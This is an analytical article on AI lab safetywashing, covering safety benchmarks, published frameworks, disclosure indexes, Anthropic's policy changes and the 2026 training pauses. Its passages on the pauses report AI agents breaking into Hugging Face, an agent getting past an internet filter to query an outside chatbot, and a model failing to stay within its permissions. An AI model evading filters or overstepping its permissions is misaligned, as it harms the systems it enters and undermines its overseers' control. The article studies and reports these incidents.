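| Exact mixture | theoretical study | no, though it shows how much relevant practice the model had |
| Filtering method | repeating the work | no, but it shows which kinds of leak the developer looked for |
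| Full dataset | building other open models | yes, if the search is good enough |

The index treats any one of the four as satisfactory, which is generous. A developer could qualify by publishing only a list of sources, but outsiders would have needed the full dataset to find the logic puzzles that had leaked into Olmo 3's training. Blankvoort accepts that an "open-data" model may lack the details a particular reader needs, and advises people to check for themselves. The European Open Source AI Index entry on the first Apertus makes that fairly easy because it links to the datasets and the lists of blocked websites.

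Blankvoort also warns that some developers claim full openness while obscuring part of a model's history. If they build on a model that someone else has fine-tuned, they should disclose the data from every earlier step. Synthetic data makes this much harder, as a fault in Apertus 1.5 suggests. Its output sometimes names another company as its creator, which did not happen with the first version. Xu and colleagues checked the post-training data and found nothing that would cause this. They suspect the cause is text generated by other companies' models, either on the web or in the published reasoning examples they trained on. Anyone can download that text, but if a closed model generated it, that model's training data is still private.

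## When a published safety standard is for show

Open-washing is closely related to safetywashing, in which a company misleads people about how safe its products are or how much it cares about safety. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the web forum LessWrong, modelled the term on greenwashing. Its main example of greenwashing is a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron. The post says Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it, but acknowledges that the source for this may be misleading.

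A lab's safety work could be for show even if everything in its publicity is true. The lab could set up a safety team and promote it to journalists but give it no say over releases. It could also test whether its chatbot is rude and call the result "safety" when people are worried about weapons.

Suppose a lab announces that it has tested whether its new model can help people make biological weapons. The announcement is safetywashing if the lab gave the model a ten-question quiz, knew how little this showed, and let readers think it had dealt with the danger. If the lab never ran the test, it is lying. If its scientists believed in a test that measured the wrong thing, their work was sincere but failed. If the lab ran a serious test and would have held the model back after a bad result, the announcement is ordinary publicity for real work. Outsiders often can't tell safetywashing from sincere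 failure, because the difference is what the lab knew.

Why a lab wrote a standard is a separate question from what the standard makes it do. The LessWrong post suggests that hotel signs discouraging guests from having their towels washed do the environment a little good, even if hotels mostly want to save money. A safety standard can likewise start as publicity and end up binding the company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements, so a company may later have to account for a promise it made to look good. Conversely, founders who are terrified of AI might promise to "act responsibly at every stage", which would permit any decision.

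### Safety scores that measure something else

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies the term in its title to research and does not require an intent to deceive. It defines safetywashing as mistaking a technique for safety research when the technique improves safety no more than it improves everything else. Larger models usually do better on many tests at once, including some that people call safety benchmarks, so a lab can advertise a larger model as progress on safety.

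To find out which benchmarks allow this, the team scored 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the team summarized this tendency as one capability score per model. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A result of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated.

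The result was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The tests of general ability agreed with one another by only 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench behaved like another test of general ability.

The property can still matter, since a model that misunderstands fewer instructions may well be safer. But a lab could have expected much of the improvement just from building a more capable model, so a high score is poor evidence of extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

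Labs can also choose which benchmark to report. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) used several benchmarks to test how safely models from 2024 and 2025 behave as agents. Among the 18 models that completed the three main tests, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' work, it came last at recognising harmless records, getting only 4% of them right. Meta could truthfully have published either result. The AgentHarm result may not reflect caution, because a model can also score well by trying to do a harmful task and failing.

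R-Judge's headline score has a flaw of its own. The benchmark has 571 records, of which 52.7% are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all the unsafe records, and 52.7% of its alarms would be right. The headline score, called F1, combines those two figures:

F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690

A program could get an F1 score of 0.69 without reading the records. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Wang and colleagues point out that statisticians already knew F1 behaves this way, but a reader who saw 0.69 in a system card would probably not guess that it could be reached without reading the records.

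### What publication tells an outsider

Outsiders can rarely establish a lab's motives, but they can ask whether a careless lab would have published the same standard. If it would have, they learn almost nothing about the lab from the standard.

Suppose there are 100 careful labs and 100 careless ones, and that 95 of the careful labs and 80 of the careless ones publish a general statement of safety principles. Of the 175 labs that publish, 95 are careful, or 54%. A lab picked at random from all 200 has a 50% chance of being careful, so an outsider learns very little from reading one of these statements.

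Now suppose the document contains promises that a careless lab would hate to keep, and only 60 careful labs and 10 careless ones publish it. Then 86% of the labs that publish it are careful, so publishing it is much better evidence that a lab is careful, even though fewer careful labs do so. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rates.

| Document | Careful labs that publish | Careless labs that publish | Chance that a lab is careful if it publishes | Chance that it is careful if it doesn't |
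|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Demanding promises | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The same calculation works from any starting estimate. Publication multiplies the odds that a lab is careful by the ratio of the two publication rates, which is about 1.2 for the general principles and 6 for the demanding promises. A sceptic who thought 20% of labs were careful would raise that estimate to 23% for a lab that published the principles, or to 60% for one that published the promises.

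The last column shows that when nearly everyone publishes, not publishing is more informative than publishing. This is roughly true of safety frameworks now. At least 12 AI companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and more than half of these had appeared that year. A leading lab now stands out more for lacking a framework than for having one.

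The features to look for in a standard are therefore those that would deter a careless lab. Cost is one, but only if it is higher for careless labs than for careful ones. The economist Michael Spence made this point about job applicants in 1973, arguing that a qualification identifies able workers only if less able people find it harder to get. A well-produced 200-page report costs both kinds of lab the same. But a promise to hold back any model that fails a certain biology test costs a careful lab little, because it would have held the model back anyway, while a careless lab could lose months of sales.

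A safety promise constrains a lab only if it is precise. A lab that promises "appropriate safeguards" can call whatever it does appropriate. Stelling and colleagues judged twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found promises so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

A lab can be precise and still promise little. It might set an exact threshold that its models won't reach for years, or rely on a benchmark that a program can pass by always giving the same answer. Careful labs may also be vague for honest reasons. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field that has far less experience managing risk than aviation or nuclear power.

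Even a precise promise does not constrain a careless lab that can break it without anyone noticing. Outsiders therefore need a way to check, such as independent testers who get access before release and can publish their findings without the lab's permission. Any breach they find must also have consequences, such as a fine or a customer's right to cancel a contract. Many measures in current frameworks are voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, so the main penalty for breaking them is embarrassment.

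### Seventy-five safety documents

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results from each site, excluding plain marketing and anything by outsiders. By July 2025 they had collected 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research documents.

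The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which studies how language makes someone's power seem natural or justified. Two of them developed labels for recurring themes and strategies by coding small samples independently and comparing the results. One then labelled all the documents, and the team looked for patterns in what the companies emphasised and left out.

The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and assigned it to themselves, governments and users. Google, for example, asked users not to trust a system's answers more than they should. But the companies seldom made clear in their documents who would face consequences if a model hurt someone. They presented safety as a process that never ends, and compared their work to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. They invited regulation but asked for it to be limited. Anthropic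 wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law.

De and colleagues conclude that the companies use the language of participation to strengthen their own authority. The quotations fit this reading, but they fit others too. A careful lab would also say that safety work never ends, because new models bring new problems, and it might want narrow rules because it thinks broad ones would fail. The study has no comparison group, such as documents from a company that everyone agrees is careful, so it can't show that careless labs use this language more than careful ones do.

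The vagueness about who answers for harm is more telling, because a careless lab would most want to avoid promising consequences. But 66 of the 75 documents were updates or opinion pieces, and few companies set out penalties for themselves in a blog post. Contracts and the frameworks themselves would be better places to look for them. De and colleagues also say that they studied only public documents, so their results don't show what the companies do internally. Someone would have to compare the documents with the companies' decisions to find out whether the language substitutes for action.

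### The argument from motive

Many people who call lab safety a public relations exercise argue that labs profit from talk of danger, so the talk is insincere. In 2026 this argument was mostly about the labs' warnings that AI could kill everyone, which became much louder after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September.

One version of the argument is that the warnings are hype, because customers and investors will assume that a technology capable of ending humanity can also do ordinary business tasks. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* (2026) argues that awe at the power of AI attracts funding, and that a slowdown might give some companies time to raise their profits before they go public. It also accuses the industry of drawing attention to what AI might one day decide to do and away from what its makers are choosing to do now.

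Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. A large lab might persuade a government that only a few big companies can be trusted with AI, or support rules whose fixed costs would ruin a small competitor. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a partisan newsletter article, accuses Anthropic and its allies of wanting to become permanent gatekeepers at the expense of open-source developers. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another suspicion, that the labs want to slow down because they are spending enormous sums on a race nobody can win.

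The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the stories about hype, distraction and capture are all clearly false. His essay, from October, has three premises:

1. Experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside.
2. The leaders who give these warnings gave them before they had AI companies.
3. As corporate plots, these would be incredibly dumb.

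For the first premise, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He also lists people who gave up money or position to warn the public, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him \$2 million in shares.

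This is good evidence that the fear is not a marketing invention, but weaker evidence that it is correct or that opinion outside the companies formed independently of them. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. Alexander says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who now campaign about the danger, was affiliated with a major AI company, but by his own account Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the industry has long set the terms of the debate and that journalists treat its insiders as the natural experts, a complaint that can't be answered by surveying AI researchers.

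Alexander supports his second premise with the career of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He could hardly have been trying to raise the share price of a company he founded years later. This is the strongest part of the reply, although it concerns one man's beliefs rather than his company's conduct.

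The same story shows that one person's sincerity may be a poor guide to what their company does. Alexander quotes the New Yorker's account of a presentation from those years, in which an adviser Amodei had hired proposed a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander says Brockman's side usually prevailed. An outsider who had correctly judged Amodei to be sincere would still have been wrong to expect OpenAI to act on his fears.

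The third premise is the hardest to assess, because companies sometimes do dumb things, but it has some support. A company that wants customers takes a large risk by telling them its product might kill them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that labs discourage their current staff from talking about these fears, which would be odd if the fears were an advertising campaign. He also cites a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. If the warnings were meant to sell AI, they seem to have backfired. The poll is weaker evidence against the capture story, because in that story public alarm helps bring about the regulation that the large companies want.

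Several critics don't claim that the labs are pretending. The Dossier calls most of the people giving warnings "genuinely sincere", and The Contrarian accepts that there are plenty of true believers. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Matthew Petti describes the fear of superintelligence as almost religious and objects that it leads to secrecy and monopoly. These critics mostly argue that the industry promotes a sincere belief because it benefits from doing so. Alexander's evidence about sincerity refutes the idea of a plot but barely weakens this argument.

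Regulatory capture can happen without anyone intending it. A government that relied on AI labs for expertise might adopt their view of what is practical. In a comment on the LessWrong post *ai regulation is unsafe*, Richard Ngo wrote that people who want regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe have not thought much about how capture could make the catastrophe more likely.

Sincere leaders can also publish weak standards. They may fear that a competitor will overtake them, have investors to satisfy, or trust themselves so much that they see no need for binding rules. Zvi's *AI #191* reports that a leak in October 2026 revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. Amodei has long expressed worry about AI, so he probably believes the danger is real, even though his company's draft was weaker.

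A sincere belief can even make a lab more reckless. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, calls the testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in negligent. He thinks OpenAI probably justified the testing to itself by the far grander goal of superintelligence, though he adds that the company's interest in selling shares may have added to the pressure for a good result.

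The argument from motive applies to the other side too. Nvidia, which organised support for open-weight models in July, sells the chips used to run them. Yann LeCun, a third pioneer of the field, says he isn't worried, and he runs a \$3 billion AI company. Their interests, like the labs', are a reason to check their claims but don't show that the claims are wrong.

### Two models withheld as too dangerous

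Critics often suspect a lab of seeking publicity when it announces that a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI made a similar announcement in February 2019 about GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It said it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam.

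Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, who worked at Nvidia and Caltech, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. OpenAI had not announced a threshold in advance, so nobody could check whether the model had crossed one.

OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. By then, two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published a model of the same size, using about \$50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People in a Cornell survey had rated the credibility of the full model's text at an average of 6.91 out of 10.

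OpenAI was right that the text could convince people, but the widespread misuse it feared had not happened. The caution could still have been sincere, since a sensible precaution can turn out to be unnecessary. Alexander describes Amodei, then at OpenAI, as anxious almost to the point of paranoia and constantly insisting that its work was too dangerous to release.

Still, OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was weak evidence that the lab was careful. OpenAI had no commercial product built on the model, so it gave up little revenue, and it got worldwide press coverage. A lab that cared only about attention might have done the same. It also took others only about six months to publish an equivalent model.

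On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it would restrict its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison wrote the same day that the restriction "sounds necessary to me". An essay in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* said Anthropic's executives "finally seem to have scared themselves".

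Others thought Anthropic was exaggerating. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI security tools, gave small open-weight models the pieces of code that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and reported that the models could recognise many of them. Recognising a flaw in a short extract is much easier than finding one somewhere in millions of lines of code, so the test doesn't show that these models can do the same work as Mythos Preview. If they could, withholding Mythos Preview would protect nobody, because anyone can download them.

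Outside evidence soon supported much of Anthropic's claim. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, though the network had no human defenders. Mozilla said that one version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. These results make it hard to dismiss the danger as invented for publicity, though they don't prove that a general release would have caused a disaster.

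By the evidence test, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release is more informative than the decision about GPT-2. Businesses would have paid to use Mythos Preview, so a careless lab had more reason to sell it widely, and outsiders could check some of what Anthropic said about it. But the limited release also had business advantages. The announcement impressed investors and customers, several of the organisations given access were already important business partners, and a lab short of computing power might prefer a small launch anyway.

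The case is less useful as evidence about Anthropic's published standard. The system card for Mythos Preview said that the decision to restrict the model did not stem from requirements in the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic apparently could have sold the model to everyone without breaking its own rules. Its executives may have made a careful choice in April, but the framework does not oblige them to make the same choice next time.

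## Whether labs keep their published standards and let outsiders check them

Anthropic did more than its framework required when it held back Mythos Preview in April 2026. A lab faces a harder test when it has promised to hold back and keeping the promise would cost it money. Outsiders can check what the lab did by comparing successive versions of its policy, watching its conduct and reading the test results it publishes. Two regular surveys do part of this checking, one by scoring how much AI companies disclose and the other by grading their safety practices.

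### A hundred questions about disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. Of these questions, 34 are about how a company built its main model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about what happens once people use it. A company earns one point for each adequate disclosure, such as naming the five largest public datasets it trained on or publishing the code and prompts behind its risk tests.

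The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. It compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from what they had already published. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14 each. Companies were some of the most secretive about training data. Eight of the 13 scored zero on all five questions about it, which covered its size, its languages, its subject matter, whether any third party had direct access to it, and whether the description would let someone rebuild it. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests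 whose results it reported, so readers of those results can't rule out the kind of leak that researchers found in Olmo 3's data.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but much of the fall may come from changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the rest stricter. In 2024, a company could get a point for any clear description of what its model could do. In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for in post-training. A company that published as much as before could therefore lose points. The mix of companies also changed, but that explains less of the fall. Without Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which the team scored for the first time, the average would still have been about 46.

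There are better signs of a real decline. Fourteen companies sent in reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 and withheld them in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points, while Amazon's and Google's, which were based on the same new questions, fell 2 and 6.

Companies that released their model weights were not always open about other things. Of the five companies whose main model had downloadable weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. (Another passage of the paper gives 82.5 and 25.3, but the individual scores fit the first pair.) Writer, an American company that kept its weights closed, scored 72 and disclosed more about how it built its model than Meta did about Llama 4.

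Wan and colleagues suggest that the difference in scores comes from the companies' customers. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build on a model and may want assurances first. That can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

The index measures what companies disclose, not whether they keep their promises. A company gets the point for risk thresholds by publishing them, even if it does nothing when a model crosses one. A 2025 audit by Jennifer Wang and others examined the voluntary commitments that 16 companies had made to the Biden administration. According to Wan and colleagues, the audit found the least evidence for the promise to protect model weights from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing about that promise.

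Those companies may have had excellent security, but the public had no way to know. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index now describe their measures, in some cases because the team asked. So outside scoring can get companies to disclose more, at least when disclosure is easy.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index grades nine companies' safety practices in six areas. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators across those areas up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. Five companies also answered its questionnaire. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even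 as capabilities grow*.

The table shows grades overall and in three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for preventing a catastrophe such as losing control of a very capable system.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
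| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some of these companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This finding deserves more weight than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing old and new policies. A C+ is an average of seven individual grades that the institute keeps confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed.

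The Future of Life Institute also has a position to defend. When it published an earlier edition, its *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that self-regulation wasn't working and that legally binding standards were the only solution. Axios notes that several of the experts share the institute's fears about advanced AI. Someone who thought a loss of control very unlikely probably wouldn't have failed six of the nine companies on existential safety. A strict examiner tends to be strict with everyone, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the grades.

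Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models. It said that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding what is safe. This objection has some merit, because an index of company policies gives little credit for what outsiders can do with downloaded weights. But the Mistral model that Wan and colleagues scored was closed, and Mistral got none of the 34 points for explaining how it built the model.

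Ranking first in the index does not mean that the institute endorses a lab either. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the institute condemned Anthropic for racing to build AI that can improve itself.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

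Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. The argument is that a pause by one lab would barely slow the field and would let less careful labs take the lead.

The timing is the weak point, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too and made the promise anyway. Either it had misjudged how hard it would be to stop alone, or the promise had become harder to keep as the company grew. Both are understandable, but in either case an outsider was wrong to rely on the 2023 text.

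The new condition is also hard to check and unlikely to apply often. To know whether Anthropic has a significant lead, an outsider would have to know what its rivals have built but not yet released. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei says the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will nearly always have a close rival to justify continuing. By the evidence test, the new pledge is less informative because a careless lab could sign it comfortably, whereas it would have hated to keep the old one.

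Anthropic rewrote the policy and published the new version, so critics could see what it had removed. That is better than leaving a rule on the website and ignoring it, but it also means the policy binds Anthropic only until the company decides to change it.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of complaints about the company in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi says Amodei responded with a list of choices that included delaying Mythos, supporting a California AI law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them. They are fair evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for safety, but they don't show that the written policy would make them do it.

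Some of the policy's promises are precise enough to check. In February, Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. The method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on 6 October. The old wording is still online, so readers can see that Anthropic didn't change the target afterwards, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

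### A threshold met in a prospectus

Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, it had to file a prospectus describing its business and risks. American law punishes companies that mislead investors in such documents. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus, which show more about how the policy works than most of Anthropic's publicity does.

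One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if it sees or expects as much progress in model ability in one year as it would otherwise have made in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so an increase that came only from hiring more people would not count.

In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The research organisation METR reviewed that part of the report with access to the unredacted version, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. "Less than 2" was true, but readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2, and METR thought that version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at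 both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

The first version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, warned that Anthropic might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated 9 November and says that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the system card is about a single model and the 10 November statement is about where the company's research is heading.

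The determination counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic could have waited for harder evidence, but by then much of the faster research would have taken place. Outsiders can't judge whether the determination was correct or came late, because the forecasts behind it are partly secret. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could help other developers. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

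Anthropic can also change its thresholds. The contents page of its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. An update may make a threshold stricter or looser, and there are good reasons to correct one that was badly set. But thresholds constrain a company less if it can change them as it approaches them.

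Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, although a reader who remembered the 2023 policy might have expected a pause. Its plans for that point include recording all critical development work, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and models, doing more security research and systematically checking its models' behaviour. These measures could be valuable.

### The pauses of 2026

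OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026. Their written standards had more to do with some of these pauses than with others.

The closest match between a lab's published standard and its conduct came on 7 August. Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework, and that it had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did roughly that before it was sure Astra had reached the level, but it also decided for itself which safeguards were adequate. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was at the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model, with its hacking abilities restricted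 for most users.

The other pauses followed failures of control. On 18 August, about a month after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic then revealed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

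In September, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses that involved tools. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, attributed the pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. These differing accounts make it hard for outsiders to tell which rule, if any, required the pause.

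At the end of that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so by the evidence test it counts for more than a statement of principles. But a company that cared only about profit might have done the same, because customers don't want an agent that enters systems without permission, and OpenAI was already under investigation over the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders could see that the model wasn't released in October, but they couldn't see the tests or know how badly it had failed them or whether OpenAI would release a better-behaved version under another name.

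Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports that it is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he also said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, though smaller experiments would continue. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

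The delay came nine months after Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause and less than three weeks after it declared the research threshold met. The threshold may well have influenced the decision, but Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice. Without Anthropic's internal schedule, outsiders can't confirm that the run could otherwise have started in November, or rule out another cause such as a late delivery of chips.

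Anthropic also began a trial of a more precise rule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It also quotes users who dismissed both labs' announcements as a way to hobble competitors. The 14-day rule is exact enough to check, but only for someone who can see when training ended and what the staff did next.

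*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that both companies cited their pauses that day while asking for stricter rules. Amodei said that only law could ensure that everyone complied. His company's record supports his claim, since its most important voluntary promise lasted less than two and a half years.

### Who can overrule the standard

A framework can constrain a company only if someone inside has the power to enforce it against the people who want to release the model. The Future of Life Institute's experts found this power missing or unclear at several labs. OpenAI's leaders can override the safety group that advises them. At Google DeepMind, the experts couldn't tell which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

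Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement, in which a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that the seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the trustees in a fight over, say, delaying a model for more tests.

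Nobody knows whether Anthropic's founders would delay a release to keep the company's published standards. Each founder's stake is worth more than \$20 billion, which gives them a strong reason to protect the share price but also makes them so rich that losing a few months' sales would hardly affect their lives. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Fortune, 2026), Sharma suggests asking whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. So far, no disagreement between the trust and the founders about a release has become public.

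### What a system card lets a reader check

For most models, the main public evidence that a lab followed its framework is the system card. It usually combines general test scores, tests for dangerous abilities, measurements of how well the safeguards work, and the lab's conclusion about its thresholds. A reader's ability to check these varies a great deal. The 2025 transparency index counted how many of its 13 companies published each kind of result and how many supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat it:

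| Kind of result | Companies that published it | Companies that let others repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of general ability | 12 | 2 |
| Tests for risks | 4 | 1 |
| How well safeguards work | 3 | 0 |

IBM was the only company with repeatable risk tests, and it is not among the labs whose models people fear most. The figures are from 2025, and some labs may have improved since. Wan and colleagues suggest that labs have a motive to publish good ability scores, which help sell models, and to withhold risks, which could help someone sue.

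Readers can partly check a closed model's ability scores without the lab's help. If the benchmark is public, they can run it through the lab's service, and a result far below the published one would need explaining. They still can't rule out contamination, where the model's training data included the benchmark's questions.

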